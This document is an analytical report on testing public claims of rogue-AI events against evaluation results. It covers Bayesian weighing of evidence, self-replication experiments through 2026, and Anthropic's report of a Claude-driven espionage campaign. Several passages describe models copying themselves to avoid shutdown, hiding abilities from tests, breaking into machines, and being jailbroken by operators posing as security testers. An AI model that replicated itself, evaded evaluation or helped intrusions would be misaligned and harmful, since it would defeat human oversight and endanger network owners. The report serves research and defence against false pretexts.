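# Checking claimed rogue-AI events against capability evaluation results

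## What a capability check asks and what evaluations measure

A capability check tests a public claim that an AI system did something harmful on its own. The checker compares the claimed act, such as breaking into a power company or a model copying itself across the internet, with published results on what AI systems have done in tests. The claim looks doubtful if no known system comes close to being able to do it, but remains possible if some system could have.

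A *claimed rogue-AI event* is a public statement that an AI system did something harmful that no person told it to do. The statement may be true or false, and sometimes nobody can determine which. A *pretext* is a false or exaggerated claim that someone uses to justify an action, such as taking emergency powers. A capability check is appealing because it might expose a pretext before investigators finish their forensic work.

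Some rogue-AI events are real, so claims about them can't all be dismissed. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) collects 22 public incident reports from January 2025 to September 2026. In each, an agent (a language model connected to tools so that it can act over many steps) did or attempted something its operator had not allowed. In 20 of the 22, the agent's action had an effect outside the operator's limits. Nearly all the incidents happened while developers or outside testers were training or testing models, and only one came from ordinary use.

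### Why someone would want a false claim

The motive is easiest to see in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought of how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. In one of its invented scenarios, a head of state gains exclusive access to very capable AI systems and uses them to carry out a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure. He blames a foreign state, invokes emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature.

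The scapegoat in that story is a country, but a rogue AI system would serve at least as well. It has no government to deny the charge, and the obvious remedy, emergency control over computers and networks, gives power to whoever made the accusation. The lie may not have to last long. Forethought expects less scrutiny in a crisis, when a head of state might use emergency powers to rush AI systems into service with little oversight from other branches of government or the public. Those systems would already be in place if the lie were corrected two months later.

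The same study warns that published test results may understate what AI systems can do, because the leaders of an AI project might be able to hide how good their systems are. When the study appeared in April 2025, no rule required companies to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally, and a leader with a secretly loyal model could tell it to do badly on tests.

In the scenario, an AI system does carry out the attack, and the only false part is the story about who ordered it. Testing AI systems would never uncover that lie, however good the tests were. It would help much more against a cruder lie, in which an official blamed an AI system for an attack that human hackers carried out or that never happened.

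### Five questions inside one claim

A claimed rogue-AI event therefore has to be taken apart before anyone can check it. It raises five questions:

- Capability: could any AI system do this?
- Propensity: would a system that could do it actually try?
- Access: did it have the connections, credentials and permissions it needed?
- Occurrence: did the event happen as described?
- Attribution: which system acted, and did a person order it?

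A capability check answers the capability question and leaves the other four where they were.

Much of this division is standard in work on loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, surveys research on general-purpose AI. It treats capability, harmful propensity and an enabling environment as separate conditions, all of which a loss-of-control scenario would require. To illustrate access, it notes that a system deployed with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. It also notes that a person could design or instruct a system to undermine human control, which is the attribution problem. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides the factors slightly differently. It calls capability and propensity "intrinsic" factors and the setting in which people deploy the system an "extrinsic" one.

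Bouke calculates the chance that an agent oversteps its limits on a given occasion by multiplying the chance that it tries by the chance that its surroundings let the attempt through. In one experiment he re-analysed, an agent tried a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs but succeeded in only 3, so the successes alone would make it look fairly well behaved. In the real incidents, the surroundings were mostly lax, and 19 of the 22 involved an open route to the internet from a place that was supposed to be sealed off. But the incident reports do not give the number of failed attempts, so nobody can work out from them how often the agents tried.

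Whether a claimed event occurred often becomes simple to establish over time, but it may not be in the first weeks. Bouke's record includes an OpenAI agent that reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. The company detected this on 11 August and disclosed it on 24 September. For those fourteen weeks, a true claim about the event would have had no public confirmation, and a sceptic could have cited the lack of confirmation as evidence against it.

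Attribution is hard for a different reason: the victim may be unable to tell whether the attacking model was obeying a malicious user or acting disobediently. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, observes that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, that is, without departing from what its developers and users intend.

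A question about access can also become a question about capability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) discusses arguments that a system is safe because it lacks access to something it would need. Those arguments weaken as systems become more autonomous, because a capable enough agent might obtain the access itself without its operator intending it.

### How an evaluation runs

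A capability check uses published results from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system can carry out a harmful task. Testers cannot let a model attack a real electricity grid, so they use substitutes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes these as proxy tasks that should give strong evidence about how close a system is to a threshold at which severe harm becomes possible.

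The most common exercise in computer security is a capture-the-flag task. Testers hide a string of text in a deliberately vulnerable program, and the system can get it only by getting past the program's defences. A larger exercise uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network where the system must work through many stages.

The model needs software to do any of this. The software gives the model the task, then runs the commands the model writes and returns the output, repeating until the model submits an answer or runs out of budget. The score therefore measures the model and software together. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested each model in its developer's own agent program where one existed, so GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Every agent started with the same security tools and short instructions for using them.

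Testers also set a budget, which they may measure in steps, hours or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). *AgentCyberRange* allowed 150 steps for breaking into a web application, 500 for the longer job of moving through the network behind it, and two hours for either. *Capture the Flags* (2026) allowed 200,000 tokens per run, well above what the original puzzles had taken to solve. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, allowed up to 50 million tokens per run on its set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, 250 times as many as *Capture the Flags*, and up to 100 million on a cyber range.

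Testers repeat the exercise because a model's output varies by chance. *Capture the Flags* and the institute both used five runs per task. *Capture the Flags* let the model submit up to three answers per run. The institute's software showed the model whether it had finished, but not whether it had made partial progress. Scoring is mostly mechanical and depends on whether the model found the hidden text. On the institute's range, testers counted how many of 32 milestones each run reached.

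A claimed event has to succeed only once, and an agent may run in many copies, so an average over five runs doesn't directly measure whether the event was possible. In a hypothetical case where a system completes an attack in 1% of runs and someone starts 500 independent runs, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. Real runs are seldom fully independent because they share models and surroundings, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of a success. A verifier should therefore check the published results for any success before looking at the mean.

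Some acts have no public test that resembles them. CSIS notes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, military systems or real crises. Simpler tests have limits too. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance from the US standards agency in January 2026, acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective of evaluation. To check a claim that an AI system had seized a military network, a verifier would have to reason by analogy from exercises on much easier targets.

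### Why a success proves more than a failure

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can firmly establish a lower bound on a system's abilities, because a system that completes a task has shown it can do at least that much. Performance in an evaluation may still differ from performance in the real world. A model that answers 60% of a set of security questions will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set, but it could do better or worse against real targets, which are not drawn from that set.

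A failure is much harder to interpret. The system may lack the ability, or the testers may have fallen short in elicitation, the effort they make through tools, prompts, training and computing budget to bring out the best a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a common class of memory error. Other researchers then built better software around the same model, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. A verifier who treated the 5% as the model's limit would have wrongly ruled out something it could do reliably with enough attempts.

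Token budgets can make scores misleading in the same way. McFadyen and colleagues argue that a low score may show only that a model ran out of tokens, and later results on a simulated network attack illustrate this problem.

More effort would shrink this gap, but *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a formal reason to doubt that any amount would close it. The paper represents each agent by which inputs it can tell apart. A model that makes finer distinctions than its examiner can hide this by answering as a cruder model would, if it can predict which inputs the examiner can tell apart. A model that makes coarser distinctions must give the same answer to two inputs it confuses, even when the examiner expects different answers. Thorough testing therefore reveals a shortfall, but a surplus can stay hidden unless the model cooperates. Working the model harder does not change this;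 only an examiner that makes finer distinctions might. The proof covers only the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task, so it cannot be used to estimate how much ability real tests miss. It does make it difficult to believe that behavioural tests alone will ever establish an upper limit on a model's abilities.

Upper limits on what a system can do can also come from knowing how it was built. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* gives a deliberately trivial example in which anyone who knows how GPT-2, an early language model, was built and trained can conclude that it cannot process audio. Because that conclusion rests on the system's structure, no amount of clever prompting would overturn it. A capability check is strongest when it rests on a fact of this kind and weakest when it rests only on a low score from a test with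 a small budget.

The usual advice to policymakers is to allow a margin above measured capabilities. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and making decisions as though the model could do somewhat more. This is sensible for a regulator guarding against dangerous models, but it makes false claims harder to detect for a verifier who suspects a pretext. The verifier must count every act inside the margin as possible, so a liar who chooses an act just beyond the published results will pass the check. Results also go out of date. Google DeepMind acknowledges that developers cannot run evaluations constantly, so the newest model may be more capable than the latest scores indicate.

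### A worked example

How much should a capability check move a reasonable person? Bayes' rule gives a way to keep the pieces in proportion, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, teaching notes from MIT, state the rule as follows:

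posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A medical example shows why the prior odds matter. A disease affects 0.5% of people. A test detects 99% of cases and gives a false alarm in 2% of healthy people, so a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by about 50. Even so, a randomly chosen person who tests positive has only about a 20% chance of having the disease.

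Suppose someone claims that an AI system attacked a network on its own. In this example, with invented numbers, the chance that any existing system is capable of the attack is 2% if the check fails and 90% if it passes. If a system was capable, the chance that it acted is 10% in both cases. That 10% has to account for propensity, access and the possibility that a person gave the order. Before any evidence about the event itself, the probability of the claim is therefore 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2% after a failed check and 0.90 × 0.10 = 9% after a passed one.

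Suppose next that the evidence is five times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A government statement with a few unexplained log entries might be that strong, since a liar could produce one almost as easily as an honest official. This evidence would raise the odds from 0.002 to 0.01 after a failed check, and from about 0.099 to 0.49 after a passed check. Evidence a thousand times more likely if the claim is true would need to be something like matching records from several companies with no stake in the story, together with an admission from the model's developer.

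| Capability check | Before the evidence | Evidence 5 times likelier if true | Evidence 1,000 times likelier if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed (2% chance that a system is capable) | 0.2% | about 1% | about 67% |
| Passed (90% chance that a system is capable) | 9% | about 33% | about 99% |

A failed check substantially weakens a claim that has little evidence behind it. The same official statement that leaves the claim with a one-in-three chance of being true after a passed check leaves it with a one-in-a-hundred chance after a failed one, which few people would accept as grounds for emergency powers. To bring the claim up to an even chance, the evidence has to be about 500 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, compared with about 10 times after a passed check. Good forensic evidence can be that strong. It then also overturns the test results, because a real attack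 demonstrates the capability directly. In the example, the strong evidence raises the chance that some system was capable from 2% to about 67%. Only a capability estimate of exactly zero would make correction impossible, because zero multiplied by any Bayes factor is still zero, and a failed test never justifies that estimate.

Passing a capability check does not confirm a claim. In the example, a claim that passes still has only a 9% chance of being true. Complete certainty that some system could have done it would raise that only to 10%, which is the chance that it acted. As AI systems improve, more claims will pass, and judging them will depend more on the chance that the system acted. Researchers have begun to measure one part of that probability directly by giving models the opportunity to repeat reported misbehaviour.

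According to Orloff and Bloom, Bayes factors can be multiplied together only when the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the claim is true. Three newspaper stories quoting the same unnamed official do not meet that condition. Treating them as three separate pieces of evidence, each with a Bayes factor of 5, would exaggerate their weight and raise the probability of a claim that failed the check from 0.2% to 20%. Treating them as a single statement by the official raises it to only about 1%.

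## Claims that AI systems can copy themselves, 2024 to 2026

A claim that an AI system is copying itself across the internet covers several abilities, and researchers have mostly tested them one or two at a time. *Autonomous replication* means that an AI system makes running copies of itself on other machines and keeps them going without human help. To do that, a system has to get through a chain of six links:

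1. Obtain the model's files, chiefly its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces.
2. Get access to another machine.
3. Get a copy running there.
4. Pay for or seize the computing power that the copy needs.
5. Persist when the machine's owner or the authorities try to remove it.
6. Repeat the process from the new copy.

An AI system can't spread by copying itself if any one of the required steps fails. When someone cites an experiment as proof that a system could have escaped, readers need to know which steps the system completed alone and which the researchers did for it.

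In November 2024 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an early analysis of the danger, which it called *rogue replication*. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR with treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. Those two abilities still have the least experimental evidence, while copying and installing a model has turned out to be comparatively easy.

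### The red-line papers

A month after METR's analysis, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI systems had crossed the "self-replicating red line". The group had tested two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B made a working copy of itself in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B in 90%. In March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 32 systems with ten trials each, and 11 succeeded at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. Every model that succeeded scored about 39 or higher on LiveBench, a public benchmark of general ability.

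The test was harder than copying a file. The researchers told the system to replicate itself but not how. It had to move its model and its agent program to a target device, work out which software was missing, install it and start everything. A trial counted as a success only if the copy then answered queries.

But much of the chain was in place before the trial began. The system already had its own files, access to the target, and computing power, since both "devices" were containers (sealed-off compartments) on one physical server. Pan and colleagues reasoned that a copy with all the functions of the original could copy itself again.

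A commentary on the first paper, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, objected that the system had not met METR's threshold for autonomous replication because it had done little more than copy and run files. The commentary granted that the system had recovered from errors and that the Fudan group had succeeded where OpenAI had failed. Both sides describe the experiment correctly but disagree about which step in replication crosses the red line. The Fudan papers showed only that a model could set up a running copy after someone had given it the files, access and hardware. If an official had announced in early 2025 that a model was loose on the internet, the papers would not have proved that this was possible.

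The papers are stronger evidence against the opposite mistake, which is to treat developers' test results as an upper limit on what AI systems can do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested their own flagship systems in 2024 and early 2025 and reported that these could do only a few of the key sub-tasks of replication. Pan and colleagues then got models that ranked well below those systems on public scoreboards to complete the whole process of copying themselves locally. They used different agent software, which made the model plan three steps ahead and state what was still missing before each action. The developers had not published enough about their software for anyone to work out what made the difference, and the tasks were not identical. Still, a verifier who made this mistake would have been wrong about local copying within months.

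Pan and colleagues also tried three harder situations. In one, the system was working on an unrelated task when it came across signs that people meant to shut it down, and it copied itself without being instructed to. In another, the target machine was poorly equipped, and in the third, the system had orders to avoid termination. They report successes in all three, which shows that each behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

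### Testing the links one by one

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench in April 2025 to test the steps of self-replication separately. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover four domains: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a protected place, replicating onto other computers, and persisting there for long periods. The researchers tested five leading models and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many components and were improving fast. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. Models struggled to pass the identity checks that cloud companies run on new customers and to set up copies that would last.

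Fifteen out of twenty is still well short of the full ability, because a system must complete every link in the chain. If it has a 50% chance at each of the six links, and the links are independent, it completes the chain with probability 0.5^6, or under 2%. At 90% per link, the probability is 0.9^6, or about 53%. Moderate progress on every link can therefore raise the overall rate from negligible to high in a short time, and a verifier who watches only the overall rate will get little warning.

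*SOCK*, a benchmark from September 2025, grades replication by difficulty. Copying a file on one machine and copying to a neighbouring machine both count as replication, but the second is harder and matters more for risk. Eight models attempted five tasks each in a controlled environment and completed 26 of the 40 model-task combinations. None got past level 2 on the benchmark's replication or persistence scales. A headline that "65% of self-replication tests succeeded" would therefore have been accurate, but the tasks it described would have been mostly elementary.

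Even when a claim of replication is true, the danger may be small or large. The AI Security Institute says the possible consequences range from a nuisance, like an especially bad spam program, to costly cyberattacks. Someone who wants emergency powers would have to show which of these was happening.

### Breaking in and copying in a single run

The 2025 experiments either gave the system access to its target or tested break-ins separately from copying. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested break-ins and copying together. One machine held the agent, and another ran a web application with a flaw that the researchers had planted. A single prompt named the target and told the agent to break in and install a working model there. A run counted as a success if the installed model answered requests.

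Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, or 6%. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 6 of 37, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 29 of 36, or 81%. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 succeeded in 0 of 47 runs and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it moved the model's files across in only 8 and got a copy answering in 2. Opus 4.6 improved mostly on the routine steps of moving large files and getting software to start.

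These counts exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs, so counting refusals as failures would cut its success rate from 33% to 15%. A verifier who used the lower rate would wrongly treat refusals as evidence that the model could not copy itself.

In the tests behind the 81% figure, Opus 4.6 installed another company's model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, rather than copying itself. The researchers had Claude and GPT models install Qwen because they cannot reach their own weights, which stay on the companies' servers. Whether a model could take its own files from inside its developer is a separate question that outsiders can hardly test. Only the Qwen models copied themselves, and they succeeded less often: 16 of 48 runs for the small Qwen3.6-27B and 9 of 47 for the larger Qwen3.5-122B.

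Palisade's most striking run used four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine and did not intervene again until they stopped the run. The model broke into the second machine and installed itself there, and its copies went on to the third and fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The run should not be taken as typical. In a more controlled version of the test, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At these rates, a system that gets one try at each step would complete all three about once in a thousand times.

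A real outbreak would allow many tries. Whether it grows depends on how many working successors each copy leaves before someone removes it:

successors per copy = attempts per copy × chance that an attempt works

The population grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy on average. At a 6% success rate, that takes about 17 attempts per copy; at 33%, just over three; and at 81%, two are enough. Air and colleagues put one replication at 30 to 60 minutes and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder, which leaves time for a few hundred attempts, more than enough at any of these rates. A lack of suitable targets might still limit growth, because the larger Qwen's files take up about 119 gigabytes and both models need a powerful graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. Few internet-facing servers have one. The researchers think that finding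 machines that are reachable, vulnerable and well enough equipped is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test this.

Critics objected to the test targets. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". Air and colleagues concede most of this. Each application had one easy flaw and no defences around it, and it kept login details for the whole machine where an intruder would find them, which real sites rarely do. This is a good reason not to extend the 81% figure to a defended company network. The objection applies less to the year's improvement, which came in the steps after the break-in.

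The outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals automating known techniques than about AI getting out of control. The experiment cannot settle which is more likely, because it tested models' ability to replicate and not their propensity to do so, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* points out. Every run started with a person telling the model to spread. Air and colleagues themselves report that the UK institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also cite tests in which models did try to copy their weights elsewhere, usually after researchers had given them a strong reason to. On this evidence, investigators of a real outbreak should first suspect that a person started it.

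Anthropic and OpenAI now give self-replication less weight in their safety rules. By Palisade's account, Anthropic first listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it can no longer delay a release. Both companies still study it, but a verifier has less reason than before to expect a published result for each new model.

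### A week inside a test network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that, unlike the Palisade agents, was not told which machine to attack. A worm is a malicious program that spreads from one computer to another by copying itself. Conventional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, but this one used a language model to devise an attack for each machine it encountered. The researchers, based mainly at the University of Toronto, released it in an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 virtual machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. In 15 seven-day runs, it on average gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. Copies made further copies for up to seven generations.

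The worm used an ordinary open-weight model from 2025 that runs on a single GPU. Earlier evaluators had dismissed models of that size as too weak for this type of attack. Guan and colleagues suspected that such models reasoned well enough but knew too little, so they wrote software that supplied the relevant facts during the attack. The worm also took full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three extra machines with flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended.

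Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, puts the worm's chance of completing a full attack in a single attempt at roughly 37%. This is the product of the success rates for the three stages: about 80% for finding the flaw, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for replicating afterwards. The worm's success rate across the network was higher because copies kept returning to machines where earlier copies had failed.

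The researchers helped the worm in two ways. Early versions kept failing to install themselves, so the group gave the worm ready-made replication tools, and the 88% figure depends on those tools. The worm's language model also ran on a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers provided, so the seven-day runs did not test whether it could seize computing power. A separate experiment tested this, and the worm set up its own model on a GPU machine and launched a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts. Every machine in the network had at least one flaw, and none had antivirus software or anyone monitoring it. Guan and colleagues accept that their results do not extend to finding rare weak spots in a well-defended network, or to surviving there once defenders are looking.

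The worm could rewrite its own program after taking over a machine, so the researchers did not rely on its logs alone. They inspected each machine directly and counted a copy only where the logs and the inspection agreed. The same precaution would be useful in a real investigation, because an AI agent's own logs are weaker evidence of what it did than they appear, even when an official offers them as proof.

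### Copies on household devices

On 12 October 2026, two Anthropic researchers published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which considered whether a self-replicating model could do without GPUs, since these are scarce and their owners tend to look after them. Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimated that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. No company could switch off such a system centrally.

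The researchers tested parts of this separately. First, they split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of memory and costing about $55. They installed it themselves, and it ran. Second, they had a 9-billion-parameter model install and start another small model on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on 8 of 9 types.

The third experiment made headlines. According to Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026), the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and planted a worm on one. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. It reached seven in the remaining trial, according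 to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Small models could do many of the individual steps but failed to complete them in sequence.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' software had launched the worm, that the worm had explicit orders to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The first two points would defeat a claim that GLM-5.2 would spread without being told to, but Anthropic claimed only that it was able to spread. The missing login does weaken that claim, because it almost completely removes the second link of the chain, getting into another machine. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, also describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. Palisade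 and the Toronto group have partly filled this gap by showing models breaking into weakly protected machines, but they used other models and other hardware.

A further, seemingly more serious limit is that the outbreak depended on a central server. GLM-5.2 installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each machine, as 华尔街见闻 reports, and directed the work from a separate server. Shutting down that server would have ended the outbreak, so the experiment did not demonstrate replication that could continue without it. Zhou and Freeman extrapolate that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and self-contained replicators may follow soon after.

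The extrapolation is plausible because a simple change already made a small model much better at installation. Nolan reports that its success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones when each attempt left notes for the next. Letting the same model consult Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, did not help, apparently because the small model could not identify what to ask.

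### What the hardware allows

Memory and computing speed set firmer limits than test scores do, and Anthropic's experiment supplies enough numbers for a rough check.

The 15 boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second, 华尔街见闻 reports, or about one every two and a half seconds. The article then considers Kimwolf, a real network of hijacked devices that exceeded 2 million at its peak. If every one of them were such a box:

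2,000,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 133,000 groups, each running one copy of the model

133,000 × 0.39 ≈ 52,000 tokens a second

The article gives the same 133,000 copies but a total of 80,000 tokens a second, which it equates to about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Each group would have to produce 0.6 tokens a second to reach that total, and the article does not explain the higher speed. One possible explanation is that each group handles several texts at once, since the boxes work in sequence and most would sit idle while a single text passed through. By the article's conversion, 52,000 tokens a second equals about 26 chips. With either figure, two million hijacked boxes would match the output of only a small part of one data centre.

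The speed of a single copy is even more restrictive. A group of 15 boxes would take about six days to produce the 200,000 tokens of one *Capture the Flags* run, and about eight years to produce the 100 million that the UK institute allowed on its cyber range. Both figures are overestimates, because a token budget includes text that the model only reads, and reading is faster than writing. Many copies could divide up some of the work, but an intrusion consists largely of steps that each depend on the one before, and extra copies do not speed those up much.

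Model size rules out more of these claims. Some of the largest models are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a single copy would take up all the memory of at least 1,250 television boxes with 4 gigabytes each. A claim that one of the largest models has moved onto household devices therefore fails this check unless the attacker has found a way to shrink it drastically.

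Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to double every few days. At three days per doubling, growing from one group of 15 boxes to about 2 million would take 17 doublings, or 51 days. A claim that an AI system had taken over millions of household devices within a day would not fit this estimate.

Evidence that a huge number of devices are infected is almost no evidence that an AI system infected them, because somebody may already have controlled the devices. In November 2026, Google and its partners broke up a network of more than 1.3 million television boxes that had left the factory with malicious software installed. According to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026), investigators held the manufacturer responsible, and it had sold access to criminals. None of this required an AI system to spread. The owner of such a network could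 load a model onto it in far less than 51 days, or could blame an AI system for what the network did. The way the network is controlled is better evidence. Google took legal action to seize the domains and servers from which the manufacturer ran its boxes, whereas a self-contained AI replicator would have no such servers.

The figure of 0.39 tokens a second is a lower bound, and better software could raise it. The limits also apply only to copies running on cheap devices. If a replicator rented or hijacked GPUs, only the limit set by the size of its files would still apply. The first thing to ask about an alleged outbreak is therefore where the model is supposed to be running.

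The table shows the state of each link in public experiments as of December 2026. "Simplified" means researchers planted the flaws, left out the defences or supplied a neighbouring link.

| Link | State | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the files of an open-weight model | Demonstrated | Anyone can download them, and Qwen models copied their own in the tests by Air and colleagues |
| Obtain the files of a closed model | Not demonstrated | Claude and GPT models installed Qwen instead |
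| Get access to another machine | Demonstrated alone; simplified as part of replication | An OpenAI agent reached a real Australian government portal in June 2026; the replication tests used planted flaws or no login |
| Get a copy running | Demonstrated for small and mid-sized models | Rented machines in four countries; 8 of 9 hardware types in the tests by Zhou and Freeman |
| Seize computing power | Simplified | 22 of 32 attempts by the worm that Guan and colleagues built |
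| Pay for computing power | Separate tasks only | RepliBench, by Black and colleagues, where identity checks were an obstacle |
| Persist against people trying to remove it | Not demonstrated | The longest runs lasted seven days, with no defenders |
| Repeat from the new copy | Simplified | Three steps in the Palisade test, up to seven generations in the Toronto one |
| The whole chain on the open internet, with no person starting it | Not demonstrated | Researchers chose the network and gave the order to spread in all three 2026 experiments |

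## Anthropic's 2025 report of a spying campaign run mostly by AI

In September 2025 Anthropic found spies using its model Claude to attack real organisations, whereas the researchers in the replication experiments had attacked only machines they owned. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published on 13 November, attributes the campaign to a group called GTG-1002. Anthropic judges with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins but did not name the victims.

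Human operators chose the targets and built a program, which Anthropic calls a framework, that divided each attack into small jobs and handed them to copies of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude mapped the target's network, found weaknesses, broke in, used stolen login details to reach other systems, and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators told it they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

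Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In its shorter summary, Anthropic adds that human operators had to step in at perhaps four to six decision points in the hacking campaign against each target. The operators approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen logins and the final choice of what to take.

It is unclear what the 80 to 90% is a percentage of. In one example from the full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. People account for about 3 to 5% of the time in these examples, well below the 10 to 20% that Anthropic's overall figure implies. Counting the work of building the framework would raise the human share. People built it, and Jacob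 Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described it as the hardest part of the system in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Klein also estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. The 80 to 90% figure may be the same estimate in another form, since if one person did the work of ten with AI, the AI did 90% of it.

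Claude often overstated its findings during the campaign and sometimes invented them. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as secret. The operators had to check everything it claimed, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What the doubters said

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that other defenders can use to recognise the same attacker. He added that the techniques were all off the shelf and that existing tools could already detect them. In response, Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements, but did not want to make them public.

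Publishing the indicators would have settled only part of the dispute. They could have helped outsiders confirm the break-ins and link them to a known group, but an address or a file looks much the same whether a person or Claude used it. The evidence for Claude's share of the work is in Anthropic's logs. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked to see them.

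Anthropic also had something to gain from the announcement. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the security specialist Daniel Card called it a marketing stunt. Anthropic does end its report by urging security teams to use AI for defence, which it sells. But it also admits that spies got past Claude's safeguards and that Claude kept making things up, which does little to promote the product. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, repeated the main claims under oath on 17 December 2025, in a hearing printed as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Lying under oath is riskier, but his testimony is not independent of the original report.

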